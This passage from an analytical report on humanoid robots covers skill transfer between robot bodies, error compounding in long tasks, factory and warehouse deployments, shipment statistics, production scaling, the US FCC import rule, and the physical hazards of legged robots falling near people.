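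For comparison, ten of the company's best operators each made three attempts by remote control and succeeded 80.6% of the time. They had an average of 375 hours of experience but had never folded a shirt with these arms, and they got no practice. With about 30 human attempts, the true rates could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The operators would probably also have improved with a little practice. Still, the result suggests that a company could record a task on a light, cheap robot and use the recordings on a heavy one that is difficult to operate remotely.

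The test was easier than folding laundry at home, because the shirt started flat on the table. The arms differed, but their two-finger grippers were similar. Transferring a skill to a five-fingered hand, or to a humanoid that has to balance, may be much harder.

Some companies attempt a bigger change of body by training a model on recordings of people and then using it on robots. Generalist says GEN-1's pretraining included no robot data, so the model had to learn about both the task and the robot from an hour of recordings for each task. Helix 2.5's training also started with human recordings. In earlier experiments, Physical Intelligence found that a model without broad robot pretraining represented human and robot recordings quite differently. As the pretraining covered more varied robot data, the representations became more alike and the model got better at applying human recordings to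 robots. This suggests that robot data can make human video more useful, though GEN-1's results suggest that a model can also do without robot data until fine-tuning.

### Why an hour is harder than a minute

Most of these tests last only a few minutes. Figure's earlier model, Helix 02, controlled a humanoid that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 consecutive actions. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* calls this the longest and most complex task a humanoid had completed autonomously. Nobody helped the robot, but The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that there is no data on error rates.

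Long tasks are harder partly because small errors add up. If each action succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ actions without a failure is

$$P = p^n$$

The table applies this to the dishwasher task and to an hour of work at the same speed, which would take 915 actions.

| Success per action | 4 minutes (61 actions) | 1 hour (915 actions) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 54% | 0.01% |
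| 99.9% | 94% | 40% |
| 99.99% | 99.4% | 91% |

Robots can improve these odds by correcting their mistakes. If a robot succeeds at 99% of its actions and recovers from nine out of ten failures, only one action in a thousand causes a lasting problem. Its chance of getting through the hour then rises from 0.01% to 40%. Helix 2.5 shows some of this ability. Infobae reports that the robot stepped back to reposition itself, or walked around a bed to fix a bad fold. But recovery takes time, and some mistakes, such as smashing a glass, can't be undone.

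Because errors accumulate, a moderate improvement at each step can greatly raise the success rate for a whole task, which also affects how to read Figure's results. If a robot has to pick up all 14 toys in a living room, it must succeed with each toy about 84% of the time to complete the task 9% of the time, and about 96% of the time to complete it 56% of the time. This is only an illustration, since Figure's totals combine three chores.

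A robot can work for many hours by repeating short tasks. Infobae says Helix 02 ran a logistics operation autonomously for 200 hours, using data from the same site. If such work consists of short, separate jobs, as parcel handling usually does, a mistake with one item needn't affect the next. But when a robot cleans a house, a mistake can affect the work that follows. If it leaves a tap running, for instance, it may have to clean the floor again.

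The other difficulty is memory, because a camera image shows the current scene but not how it came about. In one of Physical Intelligence's tests, the robot has to put exactly two scoops of coffee beans into a grinder. After the first scoop, the kitchen may look almost the same as before, so the current image alone doesn't show whether the robot should stop. On this and similar tests, π0.7 did about as well as versions of an earlier model that the company had fine-tuned for some of those tests.

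However, these tests need only a short memory. π0.7's earlier frames go back about six seconds, and GEN-1.5 has 30 seconds of memory, some of which a demonstration may take up. At one frame a second, remembering an hour would require 3,600 frames from each camera. π0.7 compresses its six earlier frames into the space of one, but compressing 3,600 frames into the same space would probably lose most of the detail.

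Developers can instead keep a record in words. After coaching, π0.7's high-level model receives a list of the instructions it has already given, which takes up far less space than images. But the list doesn't record whether the robot carried them out, or whether someone has since undone the work, for example by emptying the laundry basket back onto the floor.

Long tasks also yield fewer training examples per hour of recording. An operator can record 300 examples of a 12-second task in an hour, not counting the time to reset the scene, but only one of an hour-long task. Testing is slow too, since 100 attempts at an hour-long task would take 100 hours of robot time.

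## Are robots doing more paid work, or only shipping in greater numbers?

Robots in paid work mostly repeat one short job, such as loading a part or moving a crate, in a place that engineers have prepared for it. Public information about this work comes from a handful of sites, and mostly from the companies that make the robots. Shipments are much better documented and have grown several times over in a year, but no comparable count of work done seems to exist.

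### One job at a time

The best-known factory trial ended in late 2025. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes how the company's legged humanoid, Figure 02, loaded sheet metal at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot took parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture to within 5 millimetres, and conventional robot arms then welded them. Over 11 months, it ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) says two robots took part.

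That comes to 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. The Czech site Centrum.cz points out that this is evidence of the robot's endurance but not of its speed relative to a person, because carmakers rarely publish such comparisons. Figure required the robot to load three parts in each 84-second cycle, or one every 28 seconds, so on average it worked at a little over half the required rate. That may be because it spent a lot of time waiting for the line.

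Figure aimed for more than 99% correct placement and no human interventions in each shift, but it gives no results for either target. It says it redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model because the forearm broke down more often than any other part. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the trial equaled about seven months of work for one person.

ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel hub bearings, has put 15 Kuavo humanoids from Leju Robotics at 15 workstations. According to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, the robots at first couldn't grip the parts steadily and needed about 15,000 practice grasps. They also needed data from the factory, where oil stains, changing light and passing workers caused errors that hadn't occurred in the laboratory. The robots now load more than ten kinds of part with a success rate above 98%. Each part takes them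 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker and as little as 10 for a fixed arm.

A factory might still want the slower machine if its production line changes often. Engineers can't easily adapt a fixed arm after each change, so small and medium-sized firms still do much of this loading by hand. But ZhaoFeng's robots haven't yet replaced much of that labour. In about a year they handled some 60,000 parts in around 1,000 hours. One skilled worker could have loaded them in 250 hours. If the 1,000 hours are the total for all 15 robots, each worked about 67 hours in the year, less than two working weeks, though some may have arrived late in the year. If each robot worked 1,000 hours, it loaded only four parts an hour.

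Agility Robotics has a longer record with its legged humanoid Digit. At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, Digit lifts plastic crates from mobile robots and puts them on a conveyor. The logistics company GXO, which runs the warehouse, says Digit has moved more than 100,000 crates, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). This is stronger evidence than most because it comes from the customer, which has been paying for Digit under a multi-year contract since June 2024. Agility itself reports an accuracy of about 98%, according to Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5*.

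Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* claims more than 65,000 hours of operation and over $300 million in multi-year orders. The hours equal about 32 years of full-time work, or about 11 full-time jobs over the three years that customers have used Digit 4, and some of them may have been testing. The orders suggest that customers expect much more work from Digit, but they are little evidence of how much it does now.

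Better hardware can increase a robot's output even if its policy stays the same. Digit 4 needs an hour of charging for every two hours of work, so it can work at most 67% of the time. Agility says Digit 5 will run for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge, which would raise the limit to 91%. That change alone would let each robot do 36% more work.

Robots are slower than people at most of these sites, but not all. UBTech's Walker S2 humanoid reaches only 30% to 50% of human productivity on selected tasks, according to Financial Times figures cited in *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (Shimel, 2026). Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot called G2 that cuts screw threads into holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. Engineers can also make a single workstation much faster by concentrating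 on it. The Chinese firm JAKA cut the cycle time of an ordinary robot arm in a headlight factory from 105 seconds to 28 within a month, City News Service reports. ZhaoFeng's goal of 15 seconds per part may therefore be realistic, but each such effort improves only one job at one site.

Tau Robotics charges customers in San Francisco $60 an hour for a humanoid to clean their homes, according to Hindustan Times. This is paid work, but the price is a poor guide to the work's value to the company, because the company also collects training data while there.

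### What a failure costs

A robot that handles one part a minute fails 1.2 times an hour at a 98% success rate, and once in about 17 hours at 99.9%. Someone usually has to deal with each failure, and that work reduces the labour the robot saves.

Suppose a person needs $h$ seconds to do the job by hand and $r$ seconds to put a failure right, and the robot succeeds with probability $p$. The share of the saved labour that goes on attending to the robot is then

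$$a = \frac{(1-p)\,r}{h}$$

This formula doesn't depend on the robot's speed, because a slow robot fails less often per hour but also saves less labour per hour. The table uses ZhaoFeng's 15 seconds for $h$. The repair times are assumptions, because the factory hasn't published any.

| Success rate | Failures per hour at one part a minute | Labour lost if a repair takes 1 minute | Labour lost if a repair takes 5 minutes |
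|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 | 20% | 100% |
| 98% | 1.2 | 8% | 40% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 4% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 0.4% | 2% |

If each failure takes a worker five minutes to fix, a robot that succeeds 95% of the time saves no labour, and the factory still has to pay for the robot. At 98%, repairs use up two fifths of the labour the robot would otherwise save.

Even these figures assume that the attendant does other useful work between failures. In a trial with one robot, the attendant may stand and watch, in which case the robot saves no labor, however rarely it fails. Robots save labor when one person looks after many of them. At one part a minute and five minutes per repair, a robot with a 98% success rate needs six minutes of attention an hour, so one person could look after at most ten. At 99.9%, the limit would be 200. The practical limits are lower because several robots sometimes fail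 at once.

Remote workers can make supervising robots cheaper. Hindustan Times reports that some companies already use workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery robots. A remote worker can use the robot's arms to correct a bad grip, but can't free a jammed part that the robot can't reach.

How much a failure matters also depends on what goes wrong. A robot that misses its grip and tries again loses a few seconds, while one that jams a part in a welding fixture can stop the line. Failures matter less in laundry, where a badly folded napkin does no damage. In its 24-hour run, Dyna Robotics' first model averaged one napkin every 102 seconds and failed about once every five hours. In the later test of Dyna-2 at a customer's site, someone would have had to redo about one item in eight. The two tests used different standards, so they don't show whether Dyna's robots have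 become more or less reliable.

Reliability well above 98% seems possible for a single, well-prepared job. PIABOT Robotics says its G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error in one trial at an electronics manufacturer. A robot with a true success rate of 99.9% would have a 10% chance of such a run, and one at 99.97% would have an even chance. But this was one shift, and the company may have publicised its best one.

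Customers want to know how soon a robot will pay for itself. Xinhua reports that Aitu, whose robots separate pieces of fabric in Chinese clothing factories, estimates this takes about 18 months. The company claims a 97% success rate, but only for one type of garment and one fabric. Its general manager, Lou Lingtong, says the robots do individual steps well but can't run a whole production flow without people. Centrum.cz found that nobody had publicly documented a humanoid paying for itself on a factory line.

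### Plans for larger fleets

Companies have announced much larger deployments, usually with conditions. GXO plans to use up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids from the US company Apptronik over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The two companies have worked together since 2024, but the rollout depends on trials that start only in 2027. The robots will have to meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations in picking, packing, sorting and moving crates. If they do, the first deployments will follow in North America late that year.

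Even the full 1,000 would equal only 4% of the humanoids that manufacturers shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. Other customers are also starting with small numbers. According to Centrum.cz, the carmaker Renault wants ten Calvin humanoids at work by the end of 2026 and 350 a year later, though it says human dexterity and quick decisions remain irreplaceable. Hyundai plans to put Boston Dynamics' Atlas to work from 2028. Shanghai's city government has the most ambitious target, 8,000 humanoids on factory production lines by 2028.

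Lou expects companies to spend 2026 to 2028 testing robots on single steps, and to start using them on a large scale for several coordinated tasks between 2028 and 2030. If he is right, paid work will grow one workstation at a time for at least another year, regardless of how many robots ship.

### Shipments and prices

IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, 432% more than a year earlier. The value of the market rose by 322%, to $740 million. Manufacturers therefore shipped 5.32 times as many robots for 4.22 times as much money, and the average price changed by a factor of

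$$\frac{4.22}{5.32} \approx 0.79$$

This fall of about 21% is consistent with Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026), where the average fell from $37,000 to $29,600.

Prices fell even faster at Unitree, by 72% between 2023 and 2025, or 47% a year. But a company's average price also falls when small robots make up more of its sales, even if no model's price changes. According to IT之家's *IDC：今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近 2.5 万台同比增长 432.1%，中国独占 1.9 万台* (2026), manufacturers have started selling small, cheap humanoids online for children's education and companionship. These sales lower the average price without making factory robots cheaper.

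For a factory, hours of use can matter more than price. A $37,000 robot that works 2,000 hours a year for three years costs about $6.20 an hour before maintenance, software and installation. A $29,600 robot working the same hours costs about $4.90. But if the cheaper robot works only 67 hours a year, which may have been the average at ZhaoFeng, it costs about $147 an hour. ZhaoFeng would also need two or three robots, at their present speed, to match one of its workers.

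### Why the counts differ

Estimates for 2025 range from under 13,000 humanoids to more than 18,000. HuffPost Greece cites the lowest, an estimate of production in China by the research institute MERICS. Shimel cites another by the analyst firm Omdia.

| Count for 2025 | What it covers | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| MERICS | Production in China | about 12,800 |
| Omdia | Shipments worldwide | 13,318 |
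| Epoch AI | Production worldwide | about 16,000 |
| Counterpoint Research | Shipments worldwide | about 16,100 |
| IDC | Shipments worldwide | over 18,000 |
| City News Service | "Domestic" shipments in China | about 18,000 |

HuffPost Greece explains that analysts define "humanoid" and "shipment" differently. One might count a torso on wheels or a knee-high toy, while another leaves them out. A robot can also leave the factory in one year and reach a customer in the next.

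"Chinese" humanoids can mean those made by Chinese companies or those bought by Chinese customers. In the first half of 2026, Chinese companies made more than 95% of the humanoids in IDC's count, while customers in China bought 78%. If the same shares had applied to IDC's 18,000 for 2025, the first definition would give about 17,100 and the second about 14,000. The choice of definition could therefore account for more than half of the gap between 12,800 and 18,000. City News Service names no source for its 18,000, which may be the total for worldwide shipments.

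The analysts disagree about individual companies too. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted about 9,700 humanoids from AgiBot and more than 7,000 from Unitree in the first half of 2026. IDC counted only about 8,600 from AgiBot and 5,000 from Unitree, yet its worldwide total is higher because it counted about 11,400 robots from all other makers, compared with Counterpoint's 5,300 or so.

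Anyone measuring growth should therefore use the same analyst's figures for both periods. Comparing IDC's figure for the first half of 2026 with Counterpoint's for the first half of 2025 gives growth of about 350%. IDC's own figures give 432%, and Counterpoint's give nearly 300%.

### Who buys them

Most humanoids still go to buyers who don't need them to produce anything. IDC counts research and education, performances, and government centres that collect training data as one group, which took 83.8% of shipments in 2025 and 69% in the first half of 2026, according to IT之家. IT之家 doesn't make clear whether these shares are for the world or only China.

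The fall in that share is probably the best available evidence that demand for working robots is growing. If the shares are worldwide, all other buyers received about 2,900 humanoids in all of 2025 and about 7,700 in the first half of 2026. Their monthly average would have risen more than fivefold, while total monthly shipments rose less than threefold. If the shares cover only China, the numbers are smaller, but the other buyers' share still nearly doubled.

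However, these other buyers include shops, tourist sites and families, and IDC describes much of the industrial demand as testing and exploration. Factory robots also collect data, and City News Service says recordings from ZhaoFeng's production line are irreplaceable for training. A maker may therefore have good reason to place a robot in a factory before its work there justifies its cost.

Research demand also remains strong outside China. At the Conference on Robot Learning in November, ChinaTalk found that the Chinese hardware companies' main clients were researchers at universities and AI laboratories. Within China, the government's data centres are in effect buying robots to train other robots. The centres' demand could fall quickly if they stopped expanding, or if developers began to train robots mainly on recordings of people.

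The companies with the best-documented paid work hardly appear in the shipment counts. IDC counts only dozens of robots shipped by Figure in the first half of 2026, and Yeniçağ describes Agility and Apptronik as still focused on developing their products rather than shipping them widely. A ranking by shipments is therefore a poor guide to which companies have robots doing useful work, though AgiBot, Unitree and other Chinese makers may have many working robots that they haven't described publicly.

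A count of hours worked would largely show whether robots are doing more paid work. Counterpoint's shares imply about 4,000 humanoids for manufacturing and warehousing. If they all worked one shift a day, they would work about 4 million hours in half a year, more than 60 times the total that Agility reports for Digit. No public figures show whether they work close to that many hours.

### How fast production could grow

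Even if robots became able to do most manual work tomorrow, factories would still have to build them. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (April 2026) estimated how long this would take. They assumed that people would run the factories as they do now, and mostly set aside the possibility that robots would help build more robots.

Denain and Rivière found that production had been doubling every 6 months for humanoids, every 10 months for four-legged robots and every 8 years for robot arms. Extending the humanoid trend gives about 75 million humanoids in 2031. They don't trust this figure, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. They consider four-legged robots a better guide, since customers already use them for inspection and security.

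They then looked at how past surges in demand affected production. This table shows how many times larger output became each year before and after each surge, and the ratio between the two.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | ×1.25 | ×2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | ×2.57 | ×4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | ×1.32 | ×1.91 | 1.4 |
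| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about ×1.0 | ×4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | ×1.11 | ×1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about ×1.0 | ×1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, which they say covers the most comparable cases. It leaves out both extremes, rubber and drones. They then imagine that demand for humanoids jumps at the end of 2027, when factories are making 200,000 a year and doubling output every nine months. Doubling every nine months means growing by a factor of $2^{12/9}$, or 2.52, each year. If the shock multiplies this factor by $g$, yearly output at the end of 2030 is

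$$N = 200{,}000 \times (2.52\,g)^3$$

This gives about 9 million for a $g$ of 1.4 and 34 million for 2.2, close to the study's range of 10 to 30 million. The upper end looks too high because it requires output to grow about 5.5-fold every year for three years, faster than in any of the historical cases, including a country converting its car factories to build tanks.

Their second method, which starts from factories and components, gives lower numbers. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, though US companies could convert a car plant in 6 to 10 months. Ten million humanoids a year would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Most components are plentiful. For example, a million humanoids a year would use less than 0.1% of the world's camera production.

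The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A fairly simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million of the first kind each year and 2 million of the second, so

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{6} = \frac{2{,}000{,}000}{4} = 500{,}000 \text{ humanoids a year}$$

This is about 30 times the output of 2025, and it assumes robot makers could buy every reducer in the world. Dexterous hands could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Chinese suppliers are already investing heavily in them.

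Putting these limits together, Denain and Rivière think output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if demand jumps at the end of 2027. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million possible only if things go unusually well.

IDC's ordinary market forecast is much lower, at more than 750,000 shipments in 2030. If manufacturers ship about 50,000 humanoids in 2026, shipments would have to double every year to reach 750,000. That is much slower than the growth in the first half of 2026, but today's supply of reducers would not be enough for that many robots.

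Production isn't currently the main obstacle to robots doing paid work. Existing suppliers could support many times the current output, and most robots built today go to buyers who don't need them to do a job. If robots became much more useful, production would probably limit how quickly they spread for several years.

### The US import rule

Governments can also restrict supply. On July 28, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced mobile robots to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a security risk. New models generally can't get the authorisation needed to import or sell them in the United States, according to The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026). The government cited the risk of hacking and dependence on foreign suppliers.

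Under the rule, companies can keep selling models that are already authorised, and owners can keep using them, according to an FCC fact sheet. A waiver lets makers issue security and compatibility updates until at least January 1, 2029.

The rule covers ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), sense their surroundings, connect to a network and can work at a distance from their operator. These include humanoids on legs or wheels, four-legged robots and warehouse vehicles. The rule excludes fixed industrial arms, so factories can still import the machines that do most robot work today.

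The rule names no country, and "foreign-produced" can include robots assembled in the United States. Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* explains that a robot counts as domestic only if it is made in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of its total component cost, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. According to McKinsey figures in Centrum.cz, motors and their gearing, sensors, computers and batteries account for 85% to 90% of a humanoid's cost. ChinaTalk found that many companies that assemble robots in the United States buy all of their components from China. Their new models could therefore fall under the rule too. Makers can apply for an exemption until January 1, 2028, and the Department of War decides whether a robot qualifies.

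The restriction will probably have little direct effect on world shipments at first. By IDC's count, customers outside China bought about 5,500 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and only some of those customers were in the United States. A Unitree salesperson told ChinaTalk that the company has licences for all its current models, and Chinese vendors are trying to ship as many approved robots as they can, which could raise US sales for a while. The restriction will matter more as those models become outdated. Since researchers are the Chinese makers' main clients, it may affect American laboratories before American factories.

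## What makes a humanoid physically dangerous

Where a robot can work depends partly on whether people can safely stand next to it. Most legged humanoids pose a risk that a fixed factory arm doesn't, because they are dynamically stable, meaning they stay upright only while their motors keep them balanced.

An emergency stop makes an ordinary robot arm safe after almost any fault, because it cuts the power and brakes hold the joints in place. On a legged humanoid, cutting the power makes the robot fall. Designers can have it kneel or sit before the motors switch off, but this takes time and needs working motors, sensors and software, any of which may have failed.

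### The energy of a fall

A standing robot stores energy that gravity releases when it falls:

$$E = mgh$$

Here $m$ is the robot's mass, $g$ is 9.81 m/s² and $h$ is the height of its centre of mass. 1X says its home humanoid, NEO, weighs about 30 kg and is 1.68 metres tall. Boston Dynamics says the factory version of Atlas weighs 90 kg and is 1.9 metres tall. The table assumes that each robot's centre of mass is at 55% of its height, roughly as in a person.

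| | NEO | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed height of centre of mass | 0.92 m | 1.05 m |
| Energy of a fall | about 270 J | about 930 J |
| Energy of walking at 0.5 m/s | about 4 J | about 11 J |
| Speed of the head at the floor | 7.0 m/s | 7.5 m/s |

A falling NEO releases as much energy as a 14 kg weight dropped from two metres, and a falling Atlas as much as a 47 kg weight dropped from the same height. Both figures are slightly high because the robot's centre of mass ends up a little above the floor.

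The third row uses the top speed that China's first national humanoid standards suggest for robots near people, according to 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). A fall releases more than 70 times as much energy as either robot carries at that speed, so making a humanoid walk slowly reduces the danger very little.

The last row treats the robot as a uniform rigid rod of length $L$ that topples around its feet. Setting the energy it loses equal to the energy of its rotation gives the speed of the top end:

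$$v = \sqrt{3gL}$$

A light robot's head hits the floor about as fast as that of a heavy robot of the same height, because mass cancels out when calculating the speed of a fall. A rod as tall as NEO takes about 1.2 seconds to fall from a lean of five degrees, which leaves a bystander little time to move. A robot's knees may buckle when it loses power, so it would probably fall more slowly than a rod, but the fall would release the same energy.

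### Why the usual contact limits don't fit

Robots that share a workspace with people already have to meet limits on contact. A 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, sets maximum forces for different parts of the body, based on the onset of pain. For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons if the robot presses on a person and 280 if it strikes briefly. Under the specification, designers should also prevent contact with the head wherever practicable.

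The specification treats the body as a spring, which makes it possible to convert a force limit $F$ into an energy. With its stiffness for the chest, $k$, of 25,000 newtons per metre, the limit for a brief impact is

$$E = \frac{F^2}{2k} = \frac{280^2}{2 \times 25{,}000} \approx 1.6\ \text{J}$$

A falling NEO has about 170 times the energy of the pain limit for the chest, and a falling Atlas has almost 600 times. The floor would absorb part of that energy, and exceeding a pain limit doesn't necessarily cause a serious injury. But even if only a twentieth of NEO's energy reached someone's chest, it would be more than eight times the limit.

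Engineers normally meet these limits by slowing the arm down, but they can't do that when the whole robot falls, because gravity sets the speed. A fallen robot can also keep pressing on a person after the impact. If all of Atlas's weight came to rest on someone's chest, it would press with about 880 newtons, more than six times the limit for sustained contact. NEO would press with about 290 newtons, twice the limit.

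### Why humanoids fall

Overheating is one of the better-documented reasons. A motor's force comes from the current through it, and the heat rises with the square of that current:

$$P = R\left(\frac{\tau}{k_t}\right)^2$$

$P$ is the heat produced per second, $R$ is the motor's electrical resistance, $\tau$ is its torque and $k_t$ is the torque it produces per unit of current. A straight leg carries most of the robot's weight through its structure, but a bent knee needs continuous torque from its motor. If crouching lower doubles that torque, the knee motor produces four times as much heat, even though the robot is standing still.

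Researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University had this problem in 2025 with TWIST, a system in which a humanoid copies an operator's whole-body movements. Understanding AI reports that the motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes, especially when the robot crouched. If the researchers ran the robot for too long, it shut down and collapsed.

Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, also needs frequent rest. A year or two ago, it could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for about five minutes, then had to rest for 30 minutes to an hour, according to Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis. By July 2026, after Unitree improved the design, operators got 5 to 15 minutes of work for every 10 minutes of rest. The share of time the robot can work has risen from about 8–14% to 33–60%, which is still far short of a factory shift.

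It is unclear whether other makers' robots overheat as badly as Unitree's, according to Understanding AI, because Unitree uses cheaper components and outside researchers test its robots more. A humanoid called Lightning ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*. Heat evidently doesn't stop every humanoid after a few minutes, though running doesn't require a robot to hold a crouch while carrying a box. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) still lists heat management, durability and component life among the practical problems of continuous factory work.

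Other faults appear only after long use. Agility's technical chief, Pras Velagapudi, told Understanding AI that after some time at customers' sites, a few robots began to fall over when they crouched. They worked normally once someone stood them back up. The company eventually found that a circuit board in the leg had been flexing over thousands of steps. Crouching had begun to disconnect a cable, and straightening the leg pushed it back in, so inspecting the robot while it stood upright would not have revealed the fault.

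Rare falls also become common in a large fleet. If $n$ robots each work $T$ hours a year and fall $\lambda$ times an hour, and someone is within reach for a fraction $p$ of the time, the expected number of falls near a person each year is

$$N = n\,T\,\lambda\,p$$

Suppose each robot falls once every 1,000 hours, works 2,000 hours a year and has someone within reach 5% of the time. A fleet of 1,000, the size of GXO's planned Apollo rollout, would fall 2,000 times a year, 100 of them near someone. The fall rate is invented because companies don't seem to publish real ones, which also means outsiders can't tell how much safer robots have become.

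### Near misses and a lawsuit

Evidence that humanoids have endangered people is mostly anecdotal. In February 2025, a video from a festival in China showed a Unitree humanoid lurching towards spectators behind a barrier before staff pulled it away. The video shows a near miss but doesn't establish what caused it. The sprinting robot that hit a barrier and caught fire at the 2026 games in Beijing also endangered the officials around it, but its makers built it for racing, not for work near people.

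Robert Gruendel, a former safety engineer at Figure, made the most serious claims about a working humanoid in a lawsuit he filed against the company in November 2025. He alleged that Figure's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleged that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns. The company said it had fired him for poor performance and called his claims false.

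Gruendel's complaint gives only one side's account. If he is right about the gash, it shows a separate danger from falling, because a robot's arm can strike someone while the robot is balanced. Wheels wouldn't prevent such a blow, but cutting the power in time would. An error by a learned controller could cause one.

### Keeping people at a distance

Agility deals with falls by keeping its working humanoids in enclosures, away from people. This almost eliminates the risk to bystanders, but it removes much of the reason for using a humanoid. A robot in a cage can't easily share an aisle or help someone at a workbench, and a factory that has to build a cage anyway could consider a cheaper fixed arm instead.

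The company plans to let its robots work near people soon, by having them slow down or stop when someone comes too close. It markets the newer Digit 5 for this kind of work. Robot safety standards calculate how far away the robot must be when it starts to stop. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person. The robot takes $t_r$ seconds to react and another $t_s$ to stop, and travels a distance $d_s$ while stopping. $C$ is an allowance for the person's reach and for errors in measuring where the person and robot are.

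Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the standard assumption, towards a robot walking at 1 m/s. If the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and then stops steadily over 0.5 seconds, it covers 0.25 metres while stopping. With an allowance of 0.2 metres, the distance is

$$S = 1.6 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.2 = 1.51\ \text{m}$$

At 0.5 m/s, with half the stopping time, the distance falls to about 0.87 metres.

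Stopping when someone comes near works well for a wheeled robot or an arm, because the machine is harmless once it stops. But a legged humanoid still has to balance after it stops, and if it falls, one as tall as Atlas can land on someone 1.9 metres away. Keeping people out of reach of a fall would mean adding the robot's height to the separation distance, for a total of about 3.4 metres. In a three-metre aisle, the robot would then have to stop whenever anyone walked past. If 30 people passed every hour and each held it up for ten seconds, it would lose five minutes an hour, or about 8% of its working time.

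### Lighter bodies, wheels and choice of household

A home has no room for a distance of 3.4 metres, so 1X has tried to make the fall itself less harmful. Understanding AI says the company designed its robot to be light and mechanically compliant, meaning that its body yields when it hits something. The average force of an impact is the energy divided by the distance over which the body stops:

$$F = \frac{E}{d}$$

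If all 270 joules of NEO's fall went into one impact, the average force would be 13,500 newtons if the robot stopped over 2 centimetres, and 2,700 newtons if it stopped over 10 centimetres. Soft padding and joints that give way therefore reduce the force a great deal, but a direct hit would still far exceed the contact limits.

Low mass also limits the work a robot can do. The new Chinese standards suggest that a humanoid doing heavy work should be able to move at least 15 kg, half of NEO's mass. Holding that load 1.2 metres above the floor would add about 180 joules to a fall, and carrying it in front of the body would make the robot harder to balance.

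1X relies on the robot's design for safety, but also restricts who can test it. It told the Wall Street Journal that families with young children couldn't join the home testing programme it planned for late 2026. This makes sense because a small child may be sitting on the floor with their head where a falling robot would land, and may not know to move away. But the restriction excludes many of the households that would most want help with chores.

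Replacing legs with a wheeled base is more effective, because the robot usually stays upright when it loses power. Wheels are also cheaper to engineer and manufacture, according to Understanding AI. Such a robot can still tip over if it brakes too hard. If its centre of mass is at height $h$ and a horizontal distance $b$ behind the front edge of its wheels, it stays upright on level ground as long as its deceleration is less than

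$$a = g\,\frac{b}{h}$$

With $b$ at 0.3 metres and $h$ at 0.6, the limit is 4.9 m/s², so a robot moving at 1 m/s can stop in about 0.2 seconds. If it raises its arms and a heavy load until $h$ reaches 1 metre, stopping takes at least 0.34 seconds. Engineers can put the batteries in the base to keep the centre of mass low. The main drawback of wheels is that the robot can't climb stairs or cross rough ground. Some wheeled robots balance on two wheels, and these fall when they lose power, as legged robots do.

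### The international standards

Customers and their insurers usually want a machine to meet a recognised safety standard. The International Organization for Standardization has several for robots, but it hasn't published one written for legged humanoids in factories. BSI, the British standards body, explains the gap on its page about a proposed new standard. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and their installation, but not the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks and excludes robots that have to balance. ISO 13482, whose first edition dates from 2014 and covers personal care robots, doesn't apply to industrial sites.

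The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 doesn't close the gap. Its first part treats the robot as an incomplete machine, so whoever installs it has to make the whole workplace safe. ISO (2025) also excludes uses where the public or children have access, which rules out homes and shops.

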